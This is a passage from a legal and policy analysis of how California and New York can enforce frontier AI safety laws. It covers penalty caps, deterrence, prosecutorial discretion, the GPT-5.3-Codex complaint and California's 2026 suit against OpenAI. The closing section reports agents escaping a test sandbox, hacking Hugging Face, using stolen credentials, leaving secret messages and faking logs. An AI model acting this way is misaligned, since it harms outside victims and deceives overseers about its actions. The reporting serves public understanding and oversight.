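The UCL amounts are tiny here because so few violations are counted, but they grow quickly if a court can count one for each person affected. If the developer had falsely advertised that it always completes its tests, and a million Californians had subscribed after reading this, the theoretical maximum would be $2.5 billion. A court would be very unlikely to award that much, but even at the $9 per call that Ashford University had to pay, the penalty would be $9 million. The false statement could also count as a separate violation of SB 53.

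### Setting the amount

All these totals are maximums. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the amount depends on the severity of the violation, but neither law explains how a judge should measure it. The UCL lists factors for judges to consider: the seriousness of the misconduct, the number of violations, how persistent and wilful the misconduct was, how long it lasted, and the defendant's assets, liabilities and net worth.

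The trial judge in the mesh case used this list to set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, half of what the attorney general had requested. He found the misconduct grave because the implants could cause permanent pain. The misconduct had lasted 17 years, and Ethicon had persisted despite calls for change from inside and outside the company. Ethicon argued that it deserved a lower penalty because it had vetted its warnings internally. The Court of Appeal thought the vetting made the misconduct worse, since it suggested the company knew what it was leaving out.

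A judge applying SB 53 could easily consider the importance of a skipped test, the danger of the model and the length of a delay when assessing severity, and probably also whether the developer acted deliberately. The developer's wealth is harder to include, because the clause refers to the severity of the violation. If wealth is irrelevant, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would owe no more than one with $600 million for the same breach.

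The two models in the example eventually passed, so their developer would ask for a penalty of a small fraction of the cap. The attorney general would reply that nobody knew the results on the day of release, and that the promise was meant to ensure the developer found out beforehand. Which argument a trial judge would prefer is hard to predict. An appeal might not settle the matter either, since California's appellate courts overturn a penalty only for a clear abuse of discretion.

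### The bar on excessive fines

The federal and California constitutions prohibit excessive fines, including excessive civil penalties. In *People ex rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2005), a tobacco company handed out free cigarettes at six events in 1999. The statute set a penalty for every packet or coupon, and the total came to $14,826,200. The California Supreme Court said judges should weigh the defendant's culpability, the relationship between the harm and the penalty, the penalties in similar statutes, and the defendant's ability to pay.

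The court sent the case back because the lower courts had refused to consider two of the company's arguments. The company said it had tried in good faith to obey the law and had agreed with the attorney general on the design of its tent. It also accused him of waiting until 2001 to sue so that the penalties would grow. The attorney general disputed both claims. In an earlier case, *Hale v. Morgan* (1978), the Supreme Court of California had overturned a penalty of only $17,300 against a landlord who cut off a tenant's utilities, imposed under a statute that set a fixed penalty of $100 a day.

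These decisions soften SB 53's framework duty, which has no good-faith exception. A developer that honestly misread its own framework could still cite its good faith in arguing that a large total penalty is unconstitutional. An attorney general who learned of the untested models on the first day and said nothing until the twentieth would have trouble collecting for all 20 days.

A large developer, however, will rarely get a lower penalty by arguing that it cannot pay. In *Johnson & Johnson*, the Court of Appeal upheld a total of about $302 million partly because it was less than 0.5% of the parent company's $70.4 billion net worth. The AI developer Anthropic took in $33.2 billion during the first nine months of 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The highest SB 53 total in the example, $40 million,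 is about 0.1% of that amount.

### When breaking the promise pays

A penalty deters a company that thinks only about money if

*p* × *n* × *a* > *g*

where *p* is the chance that the attorney general sues and wins, *n* is the number of violations, *a* is the amount for each, and *g* is what the company gains from the breach.

Anthropic's reported revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That is about $185 million a day, so $1 million is about eight minutes of sales. A company of this size takes in $3.7 billion over 20 days. If releasing the two models early raises that by just 1%, the company gains $37 million, before the cost of running them.

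If the chance of a successful suit is 10% and the court counts one violation for each of the two models, the expected penalty under SB 53 is at most 0.1 × 2 × $1 million, or $200,000. Even if the suit were certain to succeed, the developer would pay $2 million and still gain $35 million from the breach. The breach would be unprofitable only if the court counted 40 violations and the chance of paying the full amount were above 92%. New York's maximum for 40 violations, $118 million, would deter the breach if the chance of paying it in full were above about 31%. The caps in New York's original bill, before the governor negotiated them down, would have allowed $40 million for the two models alone.

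The penalties deter better when a breach saves little money. If the developer had skipped the test only to avoid a $150,000 laboratory bill, an expected penalty of $200,000 would exceed the savings. So SB 53 may give developers a good financial reason to keep inexpensive promises, but not promises that delay an important release.

Making the developer surrender its profits under the UCL would help deter breaches but would not be enough on its own, because a developer that escapes a suit keeps all of them. If the developer has an even chance of escaping, the court would have to take the $37 million and add a penalty of more than $37 million to make the breach unprofitable on average. The parties could also argue at length about what the profits were, since Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss in the same quarter.

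### The European ceiling

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone is almost $1 billion, about 500 times SB 53's maximum for the two models. If the chance of a fine that large were 10%, the expected cost would be about $100 million, well above the assumed gain of $37 million.

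The Commission can impose a fine well below the maximum, and it must consider the gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate. But the European maximum rises as a developer grows, while SB 53's $1 million cap shrinks relative to the developer's revenue. The cap is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer just over the $500 million threshold, and 0.003% of nine months' revenue for Anthropic.

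### Costs beyond the penalty

The usual argument for a penalty worth only eight minutes of sales is that the penalty is the smallest part of the harm a lawsuit does to a developer. In discovery, the developer must hand over internal documents and let its staff testify under oath. Customers may then go elsewhere, and investors may insist on a lower valuation.

The mesh litigation shows how discovery can expose a company's internal conduct. The published opinion describes Ethicon's internal sales presentations and its own medical directors' testimony, and repeats the trial judge's finding that the company hid harmful information for nearly 20 years. An investigation can also expose internal conduct before any trial. Xinhua reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly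 disclosed only 27.

Less evidence exists on how investors react to AI cases. In the filing for its planned public share sale, Anthropic listed the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to the business (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). This shows that the company thinks reputation could affect its value, but not by how much. Companies list almost every danger they can think of in such filings, and Anthropic also warned of existential risks to humanity.

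Economists have measured how share prices react to enforcement in other industries. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin studied American companies that regulators had pursued for misstating their accounts. They estimated that these companies lost more than seven times as much from damaged reputation as from all legal penalties combined. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), however, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly found that polluters' share prices fell by roughly the amount of the legal penalties, so little or none of the loss came from damaged reputation.

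Armour, Mayer and Polo offer a plausible explanation in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017). When British financial regulators announced penalties, companies that had wronged their customers or investors suffered reputational losses nearly nine times as large as the fines, but companies that had wronged third parties did not. People seem to punish a company more readily for cheating them than for endangering strangers.

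This weakens the reputational argument, because a skipped safety test mainly endangers people who have no dealings with the developer. Customers may even welcome getting the models 20 days sooner. The argument is more convincing where a developer has also lied about the test to business customers or shareholders, who would then have reason to doubt its other statements. However, none of the three studies covered AI developers, and customers who fear that a model will attack their systems may react more strongly than the customers of a polluting factory.

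The evidence on conduct is mixed too. R.J. Reynolds said it stopped handing out free cigarettes as soon as the attorney general sued. Ethicon knew from October 2012 that California was investigating its marketing, but the Court of Appeal noted that the company failed to change its communications to avoid or reduce the penalty. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that OpenAI has published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards since its agents hacked Hugging Face. But the hack, the bad publicity and the state's investigation all came before the suit, so it is impossible to tell how much enforcement contributed.

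Shimshack and Ward found a much clearer effect in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), a study of water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. One additional fine reduced violations across the state by about two thirds in the following year, mostly because other mills took the regulator more seriously. Warnings and other sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. This suggests that even one penalty under SB 53 could influence every large developer. But regulators could see most of the mills' violations because the mills had to report their discharges regularly, while an attorney general may never learn that a developer released a model before its test was finished.

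## How an attorney general decides whether to act

An attorney general who learns that a developer released a model early may still choose not to act. Under prosecutorial discretion, a public enforcer decides whom to investigate, whom to sue and on what terms to settle. The power to interpret the law is separate and belongs to the courts.

An attorney general's misreading of a framework is more likely to last if it prevents a lawsuit than if it leads to one. If the attorney general sues on a strained reading, the judge can reject it. Even the attorney general's formal opinions do not bind courts, though the California Supreme Court gave them "great weight" in *California Association of Psychology Providers v. Rank* (1990). But if the attorney general accepts a developer's strained reading and does not sue, the matter usually ends there, because nobody else can seek SB 53's penalty.

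### Whether a court can order a suit

Courts can order officials to perform a duty, but they normally cannot dictate how officials use their discretion. In *Board of Supervisors v. Simpson* (1951), the California Supreme Court ordered the Los Angeles County district attorney to file civil nuisance suits he had refused to bring. It could do so because the statute required him to sue once the county's supervisors directed him to.

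SB 53 has no comparable provision. It says the penalty "shall be recovered" in a suit by the attorney general, but those words more naturally govern how the state collects a penalty than whether it must seek one. California's constitution makes it the attorney general's duty to see that the laws are "uniformly and adequately enforced", which is too general to require a particular lawsuit. In *City of Campbell v. Mosk* (1961), the Court of Appeal declined to overrule the attorney general's refusal to let a city bring a case over an annexation, and said it would intervene only if an abuse of discretion was extreme and clearly indefensible. Declining to sue for lack of staff would not meet that standard, though declining because of a bribe might.

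New York's courts take a similar view. In *Klostermann v. Cuomo* (1984), the state's highest court held that judges can make officials carry out a mandatory duty but cannot direct how those officials use their judgment. The RAISE Act provides only that the attorney general "may" sue. People who disagree with a decision not to sue can complain to legislators or vote for someone else.

### How the office finds out

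SB 53 sends developers' incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), a late change to the bill. The July 2025 draft would have sent them to the attorney general, who would also have received a summary of a yearly outside audit starting in 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025).

Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), OES "may" pass incident reports to "appropriate state agencies" but does not have to. This provision does not mention the summaries of risk from internal use, which OES must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. Journalists and safety groups cannot get any of these documents through a public records request. From 2027, OES will publish a yearly account of incidents that does not name the developers. Ziosi and her colleagues list how to triage incident information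 among the design choices that California still has to make.

Even if the two offices cooperated perfectly, they would miss most framework breaches. A developer that skips a promised test and then releases the model without mishap has had no critical safety incident, so it need not file a report with OES. Members of the public can submit incident reports through the portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but the act requires OES to review only the developers' reports.

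Whistleblowers are a better source, because an employee may know that a test never happened. The employees whom SB 53 protects can report directly to the attorney general, including through the office's existing hotline. From January 2027, the attorney general must send the Legislature and the governor an anonymised annual report on these disclosures, which should show whether employees are making any.

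Outsiders can also check a large developer's transparency report against its framework and look for gaps. The report for a new model must summarise the developer's catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety policies, does this kind of checking. The method works well for finding a missing document, but it cannot show whether the company ran its tests properly.

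Groups that complain about an AI company can also face legal demands from it. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project for all its communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups, according to The Decoder.

Finally, attorneys general learn of incidents from the news. In August 2026, 15 of them wrote to OpenAI about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). They based their account on "public reporting", citing Reuters, the BBC and Hugging Face's technical timeline. Reporters learned of that attack because it had a victim, which a skipped test usually does not.

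### Subpoenas before a lawsuit

California's attorney general already has strong investigative powers, and SB 53 adds none. Sections 11180 and following of the Government Code let the head of a state department investigate suspected violations of law within the department's remit, demand documents, ask written questions and require witnesses to testify under oath. If a company refuses, the department can ask a court to compel it.

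The attorney general can start investigating without proof of a breach. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court compared this investigative power to that of a grand jury, which can investigate on mere suspicion or just to check that nobody is breaking the law. The department must have legal authority for the inquiry, its demand must be reasonably specific, and the documents it seeks must be relevant. If a developer's transparency report omitted a test promised in its published framework, that would easily justify a request for the test records. The office could also ask for anything the developer had redacted from its framework, since SB 53 requires developers to keep the full version for five years.

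Section 11183 of the same code makes it a misdemeanour for investigators to disclose confidential business information obtained this way, with exceptions such as court testimony. An office investigating a developer therefore has both legal and tactical reasons to reveal very little.

New York's attorney general can issue subpoenas under section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which covers "repeated" illegality. The statute treats conduct that affects more than one person as repeated, so a single skipped test could qualify, though a developer might object that it does not. New York courts generally uphold a subpoena if the requested documents are reasonably related to a legitimate inquiry.

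### Eight posts

Few people are available to use these powers. The governor's proposed budget for 2026–27 included eight positions and $2.2 million for the California Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, to implement SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). It also included two positions and $618,000 for the Office of Emergency Services (OES).

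The department told legislators in 2025 that it needed eight people, including attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, and could not absorb the cost. That estimate was for the draft under which it would also have received the incident reports, so if all eight posts survived the budget process, the team should have more time for investigations than the estimate allowed for. One large case could still take up most of the team's time. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which began the November 2026 suit against OpenAI, lists eight lawyers besides Attorney General Rob Bonta.

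Technical experts may be scarcer than lawyers. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) notes that Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". A separate 2025 bill, SB 69, proposed a general AI programme inside the department. An analysis published by the California Legislature put the programme's cost at $7 million in 2026–27, more than three times the sum requested for SB 53.

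Where the penalties go could also affect which law the office uses. Penalties won under the UCL go into a fund that the attorney general can spend on further consumer protection cases. After the state borrowed $280 million from that fund over two years, its balance was projected to fall to $1.9 million in 2026–27, according to the Senate committee's figures. SB 53 does not assign its penalties to a fund like this. In *For-Profit Public Enforcement* (2014), the law professors Margaret Lemos and Max Minzner argued that public enforcers often pursue money much as private lawyers do, especially when their agencies keep what they win. An office with a nearly empty UCL fund has at least a mild reason to prefer a UCL claim.

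### One year to sue

SB 53 sets no deadline for suing over a breach. Under California's default rule, section 340(b) of the Code of Civil Procedure (reproduced in Public.Law's *Code of Civil Procedure section 340*), the state has one year to sue for a penalty that a statute makes payable to the people of California. An SB 53 suit closely fits that description.

Bonta's office has taken the same view of a similar law. The California Consumer Privacy Act also lets the attorney general sue for a civil penalty and sets no deadline for doing so. In 2023 the office sponsored a bill to allow five years, reasoning that the limit was otherwise one year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1546* (2023) called one year "unreasonably short". Investigators may have to trace a company's data flows with an expert, compare them with its contracts and policies, interview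 witnesses and go to court to enforce subpoenas. The committee warned that the office might have to sue hastily just to meet the deadline.

Business groups replied that the short limit was deliberate and that the attorney general had an experienced privacy unit. SIIA, a software industry association, added that nobody had identified a privacy claim the office had lost through delay. The bill passed the Assembly but stalled in a Senate committee on 1 September 2023, according to FastDemocracy's *California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018*.

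In an SB 53 case, the office could try to avoid the one-year limit by arguing that the year runs from when it discovered the breach. A developer could respond by citing the environmental penalties in FindLaw's *California Code, Code of Civil Procedure*, for which the Legislature expressly allowed five years "after the discovery" of the facts. The office could also argue that each new model released without a promised test starts a new year. That argument is sound for each new release, but it does not revive a claim over an old one. Finally, the office could point to the requirement that developers keep unredacted documents for five years, but that requirement does not set a deadline for suing. The safest assumption is that the office has one year from the breach to sue.

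A company under investigation can agree in writing to suspend the deadline, and may do so to avoid an immediate lawsuit. The attorney general can also sue under the UCL, which allows four years. A breach that investigators uncover after 18 months could therefore still lead to an injunction and the UCL's smaller penalties, but probably not to SB 53's $1 million penalty. New York's attorney general has more time, generally three years to seek a statutory penalty and six to bring a case under section 63(12).

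### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it. In the first week of February 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, its safety policy at the time. The Midas Project claimed that this rating triggered a promise to add safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

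OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). In the safety report released with the model, OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI judged from indirect tests and the opinions of its internal experts that the model lacked this autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy.

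Critics disputed both parts of that answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. In the group's own account, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher points out that the safety report's introduction mentions "activating associated safeguards", while page 29 includes a concession that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

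A judge could have decided this case either way. It seems unfair to let OpenAI benefit from unclear drafting in its own framework, and the company offered its clarification only when it released the model. But courts often resolve doubts about a penalty in favour of the party that would have to pay it. The state would also have needed experts to show that OpenAI's indirect tests were inadequate, and the field had no agreed test to compare them with.

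The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI transparency and safety. It would not comment on any investigation, including whether one existed. By early December 2026, it had announced no suit or settlement over GPT-5.3-Codex. If the one-year limit applies and OpenAI has not agreed to suspend it, then in the first week of February 2027 the office will lose its chance to seek SB 53's penalty for the release.

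Meanwhile, the document in dispute may have lost its legal importance. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the new laws. In it, OpenAI promises to assign each new model a risk tier for each of four dangers: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had published no tiers for three releases, from the GPT-5.6 preview in June to GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company again said it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach. According to the Midas Project, however, that framework does not assess loss of control.

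Other developers can explain the attorney general's silence in several ways. The office may be building a case, may have decided that OpenAI was right, may have thought the claim too hard to prove, or may never have looked. Early silence is consistent with all of these, but longer silence is stronger evidence that there is no investigation. Suppose a rival developer believed in February that there was a 30% chance of a serious investigation, and that half of such investigations become public within ten months. After ten months of silence, it should lower its estimate to about 18%.

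That lowers the expected cost of a breach, and it may encourage vague drafting. If a company can call its own wording ambiguous and hear nothing more, a precise promise looks like an unnecessary risk. There is no good evidence yet that developers have drawn this conclusion from OpenAI's case. Gallagher criticises Anthropic for writing a thin framework to satisfy SB 53 while keeping its more detailed commitments in a separate voluntary policy. Anthropic did so before the law took effect, so the incentive to write vaguely already existed, and the silence has not weakened it.

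### What sways the choice

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 got a much quicker response. By 30 September, Bonta was calling scrutiny of OpenAI and Anthropic "a top priority" and "all hands on deck", according to *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic* (Cheng, 2026). He sued OpenAI in November. The attack had a known victim, technical logs and worldwide publicity, whereas the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint involved a disputed phrase and no reported harm.

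The two cases fit what scholars have written about attorneys general, but they involve only one company and cannot establish a pattern. In *Aggregate Litigation Goes Public* (2012), Lemos compared attorneys general with class action lawyers. Both represent large groups of people who have little control over them. Attorneys general have limited budgets, and they answer to voters who disagree with one another and mostly notice prominent cases. A suit over a dramatic hack will probably win more public credit than one over a missing paragraph in a safety report.

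Visible harm seems to matter more than ease of proof. The missing risk tiers would be the easiest of the three matters to prove, since anyone can check OpenAI's published reports for them, but the office had announced no action over them by early December. It may still do so, as less than a year has passed since any of those releases.

Elections give attorneys general a reason to seek attention, and many of them go on to run for governor. California and New York elected attorneys general and governors on 3 November 2026, for terms that last until the end of 2030 or the first days of 2031. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced the suit against OpenAI on 15 November, 12 days after the vote. If Attorney General Bonta had wanted the suit mainly to win votes, he would have filed it earlier. The winner in New York will be the first attorney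 general to enforce the RAISE Act and will not face voters again for almost four years.

The influence of donations is harder to assess. In *Lobbyists, Bearing Gifts, Pursue Attorneys General* (2014), New York Times reporter Eric Lipton showed how companies' lobbyists used campaign contributions and conferences to reach attorneys general, some of whom then dropped or narrowed investigations. Neither Nolan nor Gallagher suggests that anything similar happened over GPT-5.3-Codex, though such suspicions are difficult to disprove when the process is secret.

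California's attorney general also has to consider that the industry employs people and pays taxes in the state. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. When Bonta allowed OpenAI to restructure as a for-profit company in October 2025, he counted its commitment to stay in California among the concessions he had won. New York has less at stake, since none of the best-known frontier developers has its headquarters there. The industry's opposition may be softening. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but in August 2026, a month after the hack, it said the law should go further, according to Fortune (2026). One expert told the magazine that stronger rules might also hold back OpenAI's competitors.

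Finally, framework cases compete with the office's other work. The same budget proposal included four positions to enforce a law on labelling AI-generated content and two for warning labels on social media. Child safety is especially likely to draw attention away, because the victims are identifiable and parents of every political persuasion care about it. Judging by those staffing figures, SB 53 was not an afterthought, but a vacancy or a large trial in another area could quickly change that.

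### The case for discretion

SB 53 arguably needs an enforcer who can decline to sue. Otherwise, a developer could face a lawsuit for publishing a promised report a day late. The attorney general can ignore such a case and have eight people concentrate on the breaches that endanger someone.

California lacked that filter before Proposition 64 restricted private UCL suits in 2004. A law firm called the Trevor Law Group sued large numbers of car repair shops and restaurants, often over minor regulatory violations, and pressed them for quick settlements. The attorney general eventually sued the firm. A developer can afford better lawyers than a repair shop, but many suits over small departures from its framework would still give it a strong reason to remove every specific promise from the document.

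Discretion also lets an attorney general correct a problem without suing. If the office had telephoned OpenAI in February and persuaded it to add the disputed safeguards, the public would have been safer sooner than if the office had litigated for years. The Assembly committee similarly said that, in privacy cases, more time lets the office discuss a problem with a company and perhaps avoid a lawsuit.

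This defence is a convincing reason not to sue over everything, but a much weaker reason for giving no explanation. An office that reviewed the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint and found OpenAI's reading reasonable could briefly explain its view publicly without revealing confidential information. Other developers would then know how to read similar wording, and critics could challenge the office's reasoning.

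### Advisories, letters and private meetings

Attorneys general can give such guidance through advice, warning letters and negotiation as well as lawsuits. *The Privacy Policymaking of State Attorneys General* (2016), by the law professor Danielle Citron, uses interviews and public records to show how these methods shaped privacy practice. In 2012, for example, California's attorney general, Kamala Harris, persuaded Apple, Google and other companies that ran app stores to help ensure that apps had privacy policies. Her office then wrote to up to 100 app makers, giving them 30 days to comply, and sued Delta Air Lines when its app still had no policy. Delta won because federal airline law overrode the state's claim, but by then app makers knew what the office expected.

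In January 2025, Bonta issued a legal advisory on how California's existing laws apply to AI. The governor signed SB 53 eight months later, so the advisory doesn't cover frameworks. Developers also can't require the attorney general to tell them how to comply. The first version of the California Consumer Privacy Act, reproduced in Spirion's *Attorney General Opinions*, let a business seek the attorney general's opinion on how to comply and gave it 30 days to fix an alleged violation, but SB 53 does neither. The attorney general writes formal opinions for legislators and certain other officials on legal questions relating to their offices, so a senator could try asking what "comply" means.

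An attorney general can warn a company without a framework law. In August 2026, 15 Republican attorneys general, none of them from California, New York or Illinois, sent OpenAI a letter telling it to preserve 11 categories of records, protect whistleblowers and stop the kind of hacking test that had led to the attack. Only a court could have made the company stop testing. The demand for records had more force, because a company that destroys evidence after such a warning risks sanctions in any later lawsuit.

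Private meetings can bring faster results, but others learn less from them. MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025) reports that in September 2025, Bonta and Delaware's attorney general warned OpenAI's board about safety after the deaths of several young ChatGPT users. Less than three weeks later, Bonta said a recent talk with the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had left him "encouraged", according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). He had unusual leverage because OpenAI was waiting for both offices to finish reviewing its restructuring. In an ordinary framework dispute, his only leverage would be the threat of a lawsuit.

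Informal approval can also weaken a later case. If a developer discussed an ambiguous promise with the attorney general's office and left believing its reading was acceptable, it could argue for a lower penalty, as R.J. Reynolds did over its cigarette tent.

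## California's 2026 suit against OpenAI

In November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over how it tests its models. SB 53 was then the only frontier AI framework law in force in the United States, and only he could seek its penalty, but he relied instead on two much older laws, the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and the law of public nuisance.

### From the attack to the lawsuit

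The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a hacking test with their usual safety filters switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI relied on a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the open internet, to contain them. The agents found a flaw in the sandbox, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to attack another company.

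Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. The direct damage seems to have been limited. Xinhua reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The agents' behavior inside OpenAI was arguably more worrying. According to Mission Local, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

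Other states acted before California. The Alabama Attorney General (2026), one of the 15 attorneys general who had written to OpenAI, announced a subpoena on 24 August. Bonta opened a formal investigation in early September. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report, he said he was also watching whether the wider AI industry complied with state consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights law, a list that did not include SB 53.

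Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November, he sued in San Francisco Superior Court on behalf of the People of California. The defendants are the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, its business arm OpenAI Group PBC, and 100 unnamed "Does", placeholders that let the state add defendants later.

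### What the state alleges

The California Attorney General's Office argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them with too little oversight, in an environment with known kinds of weakness. The office also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

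The state describes the attack as one of many. OpenAI's agents allegedly also broke into databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases of health information. In another incident, they gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself. The complaint also cites more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI admitted to investigators.

The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public when it said that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to contain them. The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

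That allegation differs from a breach of SB 53's framework duty, though the two sound very similar. SB 53 binds a developer to its published framework, which may leave out many of the company's internal policies. The complaint's introduction does not identify the policies OpenAI allegedly broke.

Finally, Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. The state says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. It did disclose the total of more than 80 incidents, so the dispute is mainly about how much detail it owes on each one. Bonta could have asked a court to enforce the subpoenas, but suing gave him more leverage, because a judge can punish a party that withholds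 evidence in a lawsuit, in serious cases by treating a disputed fact as proved.

### The legal claims

The state can win its UCL claim by proving that OpenAI's practices were unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that summarizes the complaint, lists the state's grounds.

A practice is fraudulent under the UCL if it is likely to deceive the public. The California Supreme Court held in *Committee on Children's Television v. General Foods* (1983) that the state does not have to prove that anyone believed the statement or lost money because of it. OpenAI will probably argue that a word like "robust" is too vague to deceive anybody, since courts tend to treat vague praise as ordinary sales talk. Its alleged assurance that it ran these tests under constant oversight is more specific and could be checked against OpenAI's own records.

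The second part of the fraud claim concerns OpenAI's agents, which impersonated others and used stolen or falsified credentials to get into outside systems. The state treats this as fraudulent conduct by OpenAI. California no longer allows the defence that an AI acted autonomously, so the company will have trouble blaming the agents. It could still argue that tricking a computer's login system does not deceive "the public".

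The state calls it unfair to develop highly capable models without safeguards that match the risk. California courts use different tests for unfairness in such cases. Some weigh the practice's harm against its usefulness. Others ask whether it goes against a policy found in a specific law, or whether it causes a substantial injury that people could not reasonably have avoided and that its benefits do not outweigh. If the judge applies the policy test, the state could cite SB 53, without alleging that OpenAI violated it, as evidence that California wants developers to manage the risk of losing control of a model.

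The state bases its public nuisance claim on sections 3479 and 3480 of the Civil Code. A nuisance includes anything that harms health or obstructs the free use of property, and it is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. The California Supreme Court added in *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997) that the interference must be substantial and unreasonable. Section 3494 lets an authorised public officer sue to abate, or end, a public nuisance.

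The break-ins obstructed the use of property in a fairly ordinary sense, but their known victims may not amount to a considerable number of people. The state therefore also points to the danger facing everyone with an internet-connected device. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state's examples include power grids, hospital systems and banks. OpenAI can answer that fear of future attacks is not yet an interference with anything.

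California courts have accepted broad nuisance claims before. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), the Court of Appeal held three companies responsible for lead paint in homes because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. That ruling may explain why the state stresses what OpenAI knew. Courts elsewhere have been warier. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, reasoning that nuisance law was not meant for lawful products.

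The state uses nuisance law both as a separate claim and as a ground for its UCL claim. The second use looks like borrowing, so Bonta was willing to borrow in this case, but from a law first enacted in 1872.

### Orders, money and OpenAI's reply

The state wants an injunction against the practices it calls unfair competition and an order to abate the nuisance. Vinyas calls these requests "somewhat underspecified" because they leave open what OpenAI would have to do differently. An order could require better sandboxes, human monitoring or outside inspections, and the judge would probably want expert evidence before choosing. An abatement order can also require defendants to pay. In the lead paint case, the trial judge ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for removing the paint, but the Court of Appeal reduced the number of homes covered and the companies later settled for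 $305 million.

The state also seeks its legal fees, UCL penalties from each defendant, restitution, and OpenAI's profits from the violations. Restitution may be small because the owners of the hacked systems had not paid OpenAI. The relief Vinyas lists does not include damages for Hugging Face, which would have to sue for them itself.

None of this requires OpenAI to change anything before judgment. Garrett Baker, a commenter replying to Vinyas, doubted that the case would move fast enough to matter unless the state asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case is pending. In 2020 California's attorney general and three city attorneys won such an injunction against Uber and Lyft about three months after suing them for misclassifying drivers, but it did not take effect while the companies appealed.

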